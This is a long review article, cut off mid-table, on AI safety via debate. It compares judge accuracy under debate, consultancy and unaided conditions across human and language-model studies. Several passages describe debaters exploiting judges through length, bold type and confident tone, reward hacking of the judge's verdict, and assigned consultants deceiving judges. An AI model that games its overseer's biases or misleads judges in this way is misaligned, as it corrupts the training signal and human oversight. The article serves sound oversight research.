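# Do presentation effects outweigh the accuracy gains from AI debate?

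## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways for a weaker supervisor to reliably supervise a stronger system.

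The usual alternative to debate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if those people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training produces models that merely sound truthful. Debate adds an opponent who gains by exposing falsehoods. But a judge still decides who wins, and may respond to an argument's length or confident tone as well as its content.

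One group of experiments measures how often judges reach the right answer with and without debate. A separate group changes the style of a text and counts how many verdicts change. The two groups measure the size of an effect differently, which matters when judging whether the effect of style is big enough to cancel the accuracy gain from debate.

### One question, three protocols

In an invented example, a judge must decide why a surveyor alone in a mountain hut burns her maps on the last page of a long short story. Answer A is that she wants to keep a mining company from finding the valley, and answer B is that she is freezing. A is correct, and part of the evidence is a sentence, many pages earlier, about a week's supply of firewood beside the stove. Only the models can read the story. This hidden-text setting is a laboratory substitute for a real gap in ability. Irving and colleagues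 suggested giving the debaters extra information because systems that outthink their judges were hard to find in 2018.

The unaided judge sees only the question and the two answers. She may lean towards B because she reasons that mountain huts are cold. Her score over many such questions shows how often she can pick the right answer through background knowledge and luck. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) call her the "naive judge" in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Other papers use the term "direct question answering", but its meaning varies. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), it means a judge who sees the candidate answers, whereas Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use it for a model that has to solve the problem from scratch.

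In consultancy the judge hears from one advocate, who must defend a randomly assigned answer. Suppose it is B. The consultant quotes a line about the surveyor's fingers being too cold to hold a pencil, builds a case around it and leaves out the firewood. If the judge asks whether there was anything else to burn, the consultant may reply that the hut was bare. The judge cannot look this up and can only notice that the claim comes without a quotation. In both Michael's and Khan's experiments, software marks verbatim quotations, so an advocate can quote selectively but cannot pass off an invented line as a verified one. If the consultant had been assigned A, the judge would have read a sound case, and she does not know which situation she is in.

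In debate, the judge reads arguments from both sides. B's debater quotes the cold fingers. A's debater answers with the line about the firewood and asks why anyone with a week's wood would burn months of work to keep warm. If B's debater suggests that the wood was wet, A's debater can demand the sentence that supports this. The story contains the same evidence as before, but now one participant has an incentive to bring up the firewood. To keep the comparison fair, experimenters try to keep the amount of argument equal. Khan and colleagues allow each debater 150 words a round and a consultant 300, which limits a three-round transcript to 900 words in both cases.

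The debate gain is the judge's accuracy under debate minus her accuracy under a named baseline, so its size depends on which baseline is used. If judges were right 80% of the time with debate, 70% with consultancy and 55% unaided (again invented figures), the gain would be 10 points over consultancy and 25 over the unaided judge. In a hidden-text setting, much of the 25-point gain could come from letting the judge see quotations.

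Michael and colleagues built consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a single expert tries to mislead the judge half of the time. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing an advocate to defend an answer it would not endorse makes this baseline artificially weak, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes published criticism of the same benchmark. Open consultancy addresses the objection by letting the advocate choose which answer to argue for. If the advocate chooses correctly 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees scores 90%, and debate has to beat that. Neither version is the "true" baseline, because assigned consultancy tests what happens when the adviser cannot be trusted, while open consultancy comes closer to an adviser that is trying to be right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that, outside the laboratory, a person deciding whether to accept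 one model's answer is already in a consultancy, usually without knowing which kind.

### The premise, and a warning about judges

The 2018 proposal describes debate as a zero-sum game, meaning that one agent's win is the other's loss. Both agents see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. Each agent plays to maximise its own chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, Irving and colleagues hope the game will reach an equilibrium where both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because any lie would give the opponent a winning reply.

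"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first says Bali won't work because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this without prior knowledge of passports, and she does not have to hear every consideration about either place. If both agents are strong, each has chosen its best available reply, so the exchange she hears is also evidence about how the other possible arguments would have gone.

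Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical version, in which the human judge is replaced by an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, roughly meaning that its running time stays manageable as problems grow. Such an algorithm can settle problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are easy to verify, by checking a single agent's answer. It can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists believe is far larger, by judging an optimally played debate of polynomial length. But the theorem relies on a judge designed for the purpose, which applies a fixed rule to the final position and ignores tone. Human judges are not guaranteed to do the same. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this. They discuss belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already likes its conclusion, and treat the claim about lying as an empirical question for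 each setting.

Irving and Askell (2019) develop this caveat into a warning in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Because debaters "are trained only to win the game", truth affects their training only through the judge's verdict. Debate therefore amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. If a judge drops a bias once somebody points it out, debate will lead her to better answers than she could reach alone, but if she readily accepts misleading evidence, the debaters will supply it. This suggests that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, though Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition and allow that it may differ from question to question. On style, they ask whether people judge calm, factual exchanges better than emotional ones, but they do not claim to know and allow that the reverse may be true.

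This warning affects how to read experiments, because debate ultimately has to work against debaters who have learned the judge's weaknesses. A test with unskilled debaters can make debate look safe when it is not, and a test of one hand-written rhetorical trick may miss more effective tricks that a trained debater would find.

### What training rewards

Style matters because the judge's verdict is also the training signal. For example, in Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model solves a mathematics problem and a critic attacks the solution. A weaker model judges the exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, before any penalties for format or length.

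The reward of 0.75 does not reflect why the six votes went that way. One more vote raises the critic's reward by 0.125, whether the critic wins it by spotting an arithmetic slip or by putting its objection in bold type. Training strengthens whatever behavior preceded the reward, so rewarding a debater for winning reinforces anything that moves the judge. Kenton and colleagues consider debate promising overall, but they think training will probably lead to exploiting the judge by default unless the designers restrict the debaters.

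Irving and colleagues anticipated the worry about training an AI to be convincing. They answered that the opponent corrects the debater, and that rewarding both agents for honesty would only encourage them to collude. Correction by an opponent works well for false statements but less obviously for style, because a confident tone makes no claim that a quotation could refute. The opponent can only point out the tactic or copy it. If both debaters become equally long-winded and confident, neither gains an advantage from style, and the harm may be small. The danger arises when the debater with the wrong answer presents its case better.

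A presentation feature is an aspect of how an argument is expressed, such as its length, formatting, tone or stated confidence, that does not affect whether the argument is right. These features can be hard to separate from the evidence, because a longer argument often contains more of it and a writer may sound confident because the facts support her. To isolate a feature's effect, an experimenter has to change the presentation while keeping the evidence the same. The resulting verdict shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often judges choose a side when only its presentation changes.

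In the surveyor example, 20 of 100 judges choose B after a plain version of the debate. In a second version, B's debater uses the same quotations but declares that there is no serious doubt, puts the detail about cold fingers in bold and takes twice as many words. Now 30 of another 100 judges choose B, a verdict shift of 10 percentage points towards B. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) uses a broadly similar design, but manipulates the side with the right answer in some debates and the side with the wrong answer in others. This makes it possible to separate influence on the verdict from correctness.

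### Reading the numbers

A rise from 70% to 80% is a rise of 10 percentage points, but it is also a rise of one seventh, so "10 per cent" would be ambiguous. Every such figure comes from a limited sample, so it can differ from the true value by chance. The standard error measures how large that difference typically is. For a share p among n independent verdicts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 80 of 100 judges are right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the result, here from 72% to 88%. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

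The difference between two accuracy rates is less certain than either rate alone, because both contain sampling error. If 80 of 100 judges are right under debate and 70 of another 100 are right under consultancy, the gain is 10 points, with a standard error of about 6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to +22, so debate might have had no effect. With 400 judges in each group, the interval narrows to about 4 to 16. Real studies are often less precise than this calculation suggests, because verdicts from the same judge or on the same question are not independent. The same arithmetic determines statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size.

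### Why subtraction fails

A 10-point shift in verdicts does not always cancel a 10-point gain from debate, because its effect on accuracy depends on which side the presentation favors. In the surveyor's case, the embellished side was wrong, so accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, the same level as consultancy. If A's debater had used the bold type instead, the same kind of push would have made more judges right. If each side had used it equally often, the two effects would have roughly canceled, leaving average accuracy about where it was.

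Khan and colleagues define win rate and judge accuracy separately. A debater's win rate is how often the judge picks its answer, averaged over matches in which it defends each of the two answers in turn. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer. If a debater is so persuasive that it wins every match from either side, its win rate is 100%, but the judge is right exactly half the time. If a judge is never wrong, her accuracy is 100%, and every debater she hears has a win rate of 50%. Win rate therefore does not determine judge accuracy. Converting a shift in verdicts into lost accuracy requires knowing, at least, how often the side with the presentation advantage is wrong.

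The effect of presentation also depends on how undecided the judges are. A change in presentation that sways ten in a hundred undecided judges will sway fewer when nearly all of them have already seen evidence that settles the question. An effect measured on close questions may therefore not be the same size on questions where most judges already agree.

Published accuracy gains from debate also already include the effects of presentation, because the judges were responding to arguments of a particular length and tone. Khan and colleagues set word limits partly to reduce the effect of language-model judges' preference for longer text. Subtracting a length effect measured elsewhere from the gain they report may therefore overstate the harm, either because the word limits had already reduced it or because the accuracy figure already includes it.

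## How much does debate improve the accuracy of human judges?

Debate's measured effect on human judges' accuracy ranges from slightly below zero to a gain of roughly 30 percentage points. Much of that spread comes from whether the judge can know anything about the question without the debaters, and from what the experimenters compare debate with. The advocates' skill also matters, because judges do better under consultancy when a dishonest advocate lies badly, which makes debate's advantage smaller.

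### Stories the judge cannot read

The early results were negative. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published two experiments, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. Both used arguments written by people and questions about long texts from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recounts that neither of these short formats made judges more accurate.

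Michael and colleagues used QuALITY again in 2023, with longer debates and skilled debaters. Nineteen people at New York University took turns debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team and six belonged to the research team. The stories were science fiction and averaged about 28,000 characters. The researchers picked questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but everyone got right with unlimited time. They paired the correct answer with the wrong answer that earlier readers had most often rated the best distractor. Judges could question the debaters after each round and stop when they liked, but each extra round slightly lowered their score.

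Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two protocols were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is at least partly because GPT-4 lies poorly. When defending the wrong answer, human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 consultants did so only 13% of the time. Judges did worse (74% right) when GPT-4 defended the correct answer. Perhaps they became sure of the answer when they caught a bad lie and stayed doubtful when they caught none. GPT-4 also debated poorly. In its debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated its earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. The AI result is therefore weak evidence against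 debate, but it does show that debate's gain over consultancy depends on how well the consultant deceives.

Human debaters improved judges' accuracy even though they gave judges less to read than consultants did. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, were about two thirds as long, and revealed 3.5% of the story rather than 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable without further quotation when an informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to keep producing evidence because nobody can vouch for his claims.

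They also tagged the causes of the wrong verdicts, which is the closest any of these human experiments comes to measuring the effect of presentation. The human debates produced about 24 wrong verdicts, each of which could have several causes. The researchers attributed about two to rhetoric and style, and about three to a judge who gave too much weight to superficial features of how the honest debater argued. Much more often, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence (46% of errors) or the judge had missed a clear argument (38%). At face value, presentation contributed to at most five errors in 154 debates, or about 3 percentage points of accuracy. The real figure could be higher, since researchers can only tag what they notice. The errors also don't include cases where style pushed a judge towards the right answer.

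The comparison is weaker because the formats started at different times. Debates began in February 2023, but the team only added consultancy in June and AI debaters in July, and the mix of participants changed over that period. Practice may have helped the later consultancy judges, which would make the 10-point gap an underestimate, but the change in participants could have either widened or narrowed it.

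Khan and colleagues then found a clear gain with AI debaters. They had GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, write 16 drafts of each argument, and a preference model chose the most persuasive. Thirty people trained as judges. The team kept 21 of them based on their agreement with other judges and the quality of their written explanations, to avoid selecting for accuracy. In the test phase, these judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided.

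Khan and colleagues ran each protocol in two forms. In the interactive form, judges questioned the models themselves. In the static form, they read a finished transcript, and for consultancy GPT-4 Turbo had asked the questions instead. Debate beat consultancy in both the static form (p = 0.001) and the interactive form (p = 0.048). Judges were equally accurate in both forms of debate, so asking questions did not help them, which surprised the researchers. When judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations.

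It is unclear why these two experiments succeeded when those of 2022 found no improvement. Interaction probably doesn't explain the difference, since Khan's static debates also improved accuracy. More chances for rebuttal may have helped. In Michael's human debates, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. But Khan's debates improved accuracy with only three rounds, whereas Parrish and colleagues found no improvement with two turns. The later experiments also used trained advocates or drafts selected for persuasiveness, and their judges had much more practice.

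### Why hidden text produces such large gains

Unaided judges in a hidden-text setting are close to guessing by design. The stories are fiction, so general knowledge is little use, and the experimenters deliberately chose a tempting wrong answer. Khan's unaided judges scored only 10 points above chance. Michael and colleagues had no unaided group, but they asked judges for their estimates before anyone had argued, and in 91% of debates the judge gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

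The unaided judge also has a lot of room to improve. Readers with the full text reach 89% on the hard QuALITY questions, and Khan and colleagues expect the ceiling on their own, more carefully filtered questions to be higher. Debate would have closed 28 points of a 29-point gap between the unaided judge and the informed reader if that ceiling were 89%, or 28 points of a 40-point gap if it were 100%.

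Most of that 28-point gain does not need an opponent. It splits into two steps:

- from 60% to 78%, when the judge gets to read one advocate's arguments and quotations (18 points)
- from 78% to 88%, when a second advocate argues against the first (10 points)

If we assume that judges would score 50% unaided, Michael's results with human advocates follow a similar pattern, with consultancy adding about 24 points and debate adding 10 more. Even an advocate who is working against the judge gives her some information when he has to quote a story she hasn't read. Michael's judges were still right 60% of the time when a human consultant defended the wrong answer, which is above the assumed 50%.

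In estimating how much presentation style could undo, the 10-point gain from having an opponent is more relevant than the full 28-point gain. If the two advocates' style distracted the judge from the rebuttals, she might lose the benefit of having an opponent but still keep much of what she learned from the quotations.

### Claims on which judges already have views

The more recent experiments use questions about the real world instead of a hidden story, so judges start with some knowledge and some mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, including one comparing homemade cloth masks with surgical ones. The judges were 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with skeptical ones. GPT-4o, released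 in May 2024, argued for three rounds with reference sources to cite, and judges could ask questions. Before and after the session, each judge said whether the claim was true.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The difference in final accuracy, about 10 points, was significant (p < 0.01), but it came mainly from judges with mainstream views, who finished at 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. Skeptical judges finished at 69.0% and 64.3%, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues also tested debate on climate claims with language models as judges, but those results aren't evidence about human judges.

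Consultancy changed judges' average accuracy only slightly because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Rahman and colleagues break the sessions down by whether the consultant was right and whether he agreed with the judge. When those groups are combined by whether he was right, judges' accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% with a consultant arguing for the correct verdict. It fell slightly more, from about 61% to 37%, with one arguing for the wrong verdict. Judges handled misleading consultants better in Michael's hidden-text sessions, where they stayed above chance against a human consultant. The tasks, judges and consultants all differ between the studies, so it is unclear which difference is responsible.

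Tone probably contributed little to this. Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify the advocates' methods. Conflicting evidence was the most common, appearing in about two thirds of debates, while stories, rapport and appeals to empathy were rare. The advocates were GPT-4o with its ordinary training and a prompt, and a debater trained to win might argue differently.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, used the most recent debater of the group, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The claims concerned ten technologies and discoveries that most people know only vaguely, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and mirror molecules. For example, participants decided whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and concluded that they were not viable. The researchers wrote the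 true and false statements themselves, without having domain experts check them. Participants were recruited online through Prolific, and each judged only one session, so they had none of the practice that Khan's judges had.

In the main debate condition, accuracy among 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). In consultancy, accuracy among 80 people fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. A further 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, against 50.6% on the claim they had judged beforehand, but that result was not significantly better than guessing.

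Random guessing cannot fully explain the group's improvement. Because only 41% were right before the debate, the group could have improved to about 50% by abandoning its first answers and tossing coins. But coin tossing would have led about 19 of the 38 people who were initially right to switch to a wrong answer, and only four did. Of the 54 who were initially wrong, 19 changed to the right answer.

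The switches also suggest that an opponent helps a human judge mainly by keeping her from being talked out of a correct answer. In consultancy, 16 of the 39 people who started out wrong switched to the correct answer, about the same rate as in debate (41% against 35%). But 18 of the 41 who started out right abandoned the correct answer, about four times the rate in debate (44% against 11%). Rahman's mainstream judges showed a similar pattern, switching from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

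In the October experiment, judges became more confident under both protocols, but the increase was larger under consultancy, which did not help them. Consultancy judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate judges' average confidence rose from 58 to 68. A rise in a judge's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the protocol helped her.

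### Final accuracy or improvement?

Both experiments with real-world claims measured accuracy before and after, and in both, the debate and consultancy groups started at different levels. This leaves two ways to state the debate gain. One can compare where the groups finished:

gap in final accuracy = debate after − consultancy after

Or one can compare how far each group moved:

gap in improvement = (debate after − debate before) − (consultancy after − consultancy before)

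The final gap in accuracy and the gap in improvement differ by exactly the gap at the start. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, debate judges finished 10.1 points ahead of consultancy judges (70.1 vs. 60.0). Debate judges improved by 6.9 points and consultancy judges lost 1.4, so the gap in improvement is 8.3 points. The debate group started only 1.8 points ahead, so the choice of measure hardly matters. It matters more among skeptical judges, where debate's 4.7-point final lead shrinks to a 2.0-point lead in improvement because the debate group started 2.7 points higher.

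In the October experiment, the size of debate's advantage depends on whether we compare final accuracy or improvement. Debate judges finished 8.9 points ahead of consultancy judges (57.6 − 48.75). But debate judges improved by 16.3 points while consultancy judges lost 2.5, a difference of 18.8 points. The second figure is larger because the debate group began almost 10 points behind, and comparing improvement counts its full recovery from that deficit as an effect of debate.

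If the starting gap arose by chance, some of it would have closed on a second answer whatever the judges read, so the 18.8-point estimate probably overstates debate's advantage. The 8.9-point estimate doesn't account for the debate group's real disadvantage at the start, which came partly from who was in each group. Every participant first said whether the technology in question existed at all, and 60% of the consultancy group got this right, compared with 51% of the debate group. The final gap between debate and consultancy was 11.9 points among those who got it right and 10.1 among those who got it wrong. An adjusted estimate would normally fall between 8.9 and 18.8 points.

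Two more groups in the same experiment read the same kind of debates, and each person gave a verdict before discussing it with others. One group improved by 11.0 points and the other by 3.8, both less than the headline 16.3, and neither change was significant on its own. Pooling all three groups gives about 320 people, whose accuracy rose from roughly 48% to 59%. They finished about 10 points above the consultancy group and improved by about 13 points more. Comparing final accuracy and comparing improvement therefore now give nearly the same estimate of debate's advantage, and the 16.3-point gain seems to be at the high end of the experiment's results.

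After this correction, final accuracy is about 10 points higher with debate than with assigned consultancy in four comparisons: Michael's human debaters, Khan's GPT-4 Turbo, Rahman's GPT-4o and the pooled Claude Opus 4.5 groups. Results from samples of this size could easily have differed more, so some of the agreement is luck. Still, 10 points is a reasonable estimate of how much an opponent improves accuracy when the alternative is an adviser who is wrong half the time.

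### An adviser who is usually right

One objection to using assigned consultancy as a baseline is that real advisers are usually right more than half the time. Rahman's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Judges scored about 84% when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If the consultant is right in a share *c* of cases, the judges' accuracy should be about 0.84*c* + 0.37(1 − *c*). This exceeds debate's 70% when *c* is above about 0.7, so an adviser who was right more often than that would have made these judges more accurate than the debate did. The estimate assumes that judges would trust such an adviser as much as they trusted the assigned consultant, and that the adviser's honest mistakes would be as persuasive as the consultant's assigned ones.

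*Confirmation bias* reports an experiment close to that situation. In its first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. All of them could chat freely with a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they knew it was right most of the time. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was correct on exactly three of the four. Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, which amounts to a single-turn debate.

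Participants who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted. The difference is small, and the arguments had no significant effect on improvement in the planned test. Neither group had a one-sided advocate like those in Michael and Khan. The chat-only group is closer to open consultancy. A participant who always accepted the model's answer would have been right 75% of the time, more often than either group.

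People who read the two-sided arguments did move less far towards the model's answer, and in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong. But they also resisted it more when it was right, and their stated probabilities were further from the truth overall. When an adviser is correct three times in four, extra skepticism helps only if it is concentrated on the wrong answers, and one round of opposing arguments did not concentrate it enough. The model was weak even by the standards of 2023, and a single turn of arguments had already failed in work by Parrish and colleagues, so this result is more a lower bound on what two-sided help can do than a verdict on debate.

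### Gains by baseline

The table groups the results by what each experiment compared with debate. Accuracies are percentages and gains are percentage points. Michael's unaided score of about 50% is inferred from judges' opening estimates. The pooled row combines the three groups that read a debate on the claim they were judging.

| Baseline | Experiment | Who argued | Debate | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
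| No arguments | Parrish and colleagues, one and two turns | People | – | – | None found |
| Unaided judge | Michael and colleagues | People | 84 | about 50 | about +34 |
| Unaided judge | Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78 | about 50 | about +28 |
| Unaided judge | Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88 | 60 | +28 |
| Same judges before the debate | Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70.1 | 63.2 | +6.9 |
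| Same judges before the debate | *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, main group | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6 | 41.3 | +16.3 |
| Same judges before the debate | The same experiment, pooled | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 59 | about 48 | about +10 |
| Assigned consultancy, final accuracy | Michael and colleagues | People | 84 | 74 | +10 |
| Assigned consultancy, final accuracy | Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78 | 80 | −2 |
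| Assigned consultancy, final accuracy | Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88 | 78 | +10 |
| Assigned consultancy, final accuracy | Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70.1 | 60.0 | +10.1 |
| Assigned consultancy, final accuracy | *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, main group | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6 | 48.75 | +8.9 |
| Assigned consultancy, improvement | Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | +6.9 | −1.4 | +8.3 |
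| Assigned consultancy, improvement | *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, main group | Claude Opus 4.5 | +16.3 | −2.5 | +18.8 |
| Free chat with a model that is right 75% of the time | *Confirmation bias*, two-sided arguments plus chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo in the chat | 73 | 69 | +4 |

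## How much does debate improve the accuracy of language-model judges?

Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so anyone who trains models on debates will probably need a language model to judge most of them. The benefit of debate to these judges depends mainly on what information they have. When the debaters have a text that the judge lacks, debate raises accuracy by up to 28 points over an unaided judge. When the judge has the whole problem, debate usually adds little or nothing, though a critic that is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers can still help.

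### Judges that cannot see the text

Khan and colleagues had language models as well as people judge their reading-comprehension debates. The models were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% unaided. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between unaided models and one with the full story.

In that study, debate improved accuracy over the unaided judge by 28 points for both models and people. Its gain over consultancy was 22 points for models but only 10 for people, because people did much better with consultancy than the models did. Consultants are assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed them would score 50%, and the models came close to that. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) notes that Khan's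 judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Much of the 22-point gain therefore reflects how readily the judge believed consultants.

Khan and colleagues also removed either the quotations or the arguments from the transcripts. Judges did worse with arguments alone, as one would expect when nothing stops an advocate from inventing evidence. But they did better with quotations alone than with both, so on balance the advocates' own words helped the wrong side. Misleading reasoning or persuasive wording could explain this, and the test can't separate the two.

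### How much does rebuttal add?

A debate differs from a consultancy in two ways: the judge hears a case for each answer, and the advocates can reply to each other. Arnesen and colleagues separated these by adding two baselines between consultancy and debate. They used the same kind of hidden-text task, with 433 questions and small debaters built on Llama 3 8B. Their judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts, because the original sided with the consultant 72% of the time. Averaged over the training stages, the judge's accuracy was:

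- 68% with ordinary consultancy
- 72% with "ensembled" consultancy, where the judge scores a separate consultancy for each answer and the researchers average the scores
- 75% with double consultancy, where the judge reads both cases in one transcript but neither advocate has seen the other's
- 77% with debate

With a less gullible judge, debate's gain over ordinary consultancy is 9 points rather than 22, although the debaters also differ between the two studies. Seven of those 9 points come from the judge hearing both cases, without any rebuttal. The other 2 may come from training rather than rebuttal, because the consultants were trained to win consultancies and the debaters to win debates. One-turn debates, which allow no replies, also produced verdicts as accurate as those from two-turn debates.

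This fits poorly with the original argument for debate, which relies on the opponent refuting lies. An 8-billion-parameter model may just be bad at refutation, but model judges didn't benefit from additional rounds with Khan's much stronger debaters either, and GPT-3.5 became a worse judge after the second round. If judges benefit mainly from comparing two cases side by side, a difference in how the cases are presented could interfere with that comparison.

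### Judges that can see the whole problem

A person supervising a much more capable system may have all the relevant information and still be unable to reason through it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate helps in such cases. This Google DeepMind paper is separate from the 2026 training study described earlier. They sampled 128 two-answer questions from each of nine sets. Three sets hid a text from the judge, five covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science with nothing hidden, and one combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

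Debate beat assigned consultancy on all types of task. Against the unaided judge, the result depended on whether there was a hidden text. Where there was one, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, but simply giving the judge the text helped more. On the text-only questions with nothing hidden:

- GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate (p = 0.037)
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference (p = 0.1)
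- Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more accurate unaided

The questions with images showed no clear difference either (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues give little weight to the results from Gemma 7B, which they consider too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. That is reasonable, but it leaves two judges, and the improvement for one of them was barely statistically significant.

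They suspect that the judges' training is partly responsible, since developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge debates. Their reading of 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged wrongly gives this some support. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made its own logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. The other 12 were about common misconceptions, and six of those errors came from ambiguous wording in the question. A debater steered an inattentive judge towards part of the question in only two of the 24 debates, the closest any came to an error caused by presentation.

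### What if the consultant can choose?

Assigned consultancy may be too easy to beat, so in March 2024 Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy, where the consultant chooses its own answer, as a fairer comparison.

Kenton and colleagues tested this by reusing their transcripts. They kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer was the one the model would have given if asked directly. For comparison, they marked one side of each debate as the model's own choice and called this "open debate". The model's choice was correct for 88% of questions with hidden text, 84% of text-only questions without hidden text, and 71% of questions with images.

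On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. So in this study, debate's advantage in overall accuracy disappears when the consultant can choose which answer to argue for.

Debate still had one advantage. When the model chose a wrong answer, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate than in a consultancy. They were also slightly less likely to accept its right answers, and right answers were far more common. If the model is right in a share *c* of cases, debate raises overall accuracy only when

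(1 − *c*) × (points gained when the model is wrong) > *c* × (points lost when it is right)

When 84% of the model's answers are correct (*c* = 0.84), debate improves the judge's overall accuracy only if it adds more than five percentage points on the wrong answers for every point it loses on the right ones. At *c* = 0.71, it needs to add only about two and a half. A developer may still prefer debate even when overall accuracy is equal, because a judge who accepts wrong answers rewards the model for giving them.

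Judges also did worse when a consultant had chosen the wrong answer than when the experimenters had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because models make mistakes on harder questions, which judges are also more likely to get wrong. If the same is true of people, an adviser would need to be right slightly more often than the 70% estimated from Rahman's data to outperform debate.

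### A critic that is free to agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published the most detailed recent comparison of debate with open consultancy. In their version of debate, a proposer writes an answer and a critic says whether it agrees. Both then argue for their positions, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. This is looser than the 2018 format because the critic may agree with the proposer. In the baseline, the same proposer defends the same answer with no critic.

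The judge could see the whole problem. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, where hidden tests check the code, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid. The table shows the gain for each pairing of debater and judge in macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect answers equally. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict, instead of only summarizing what it had read.

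| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 points (95% interval) | Judge checks for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
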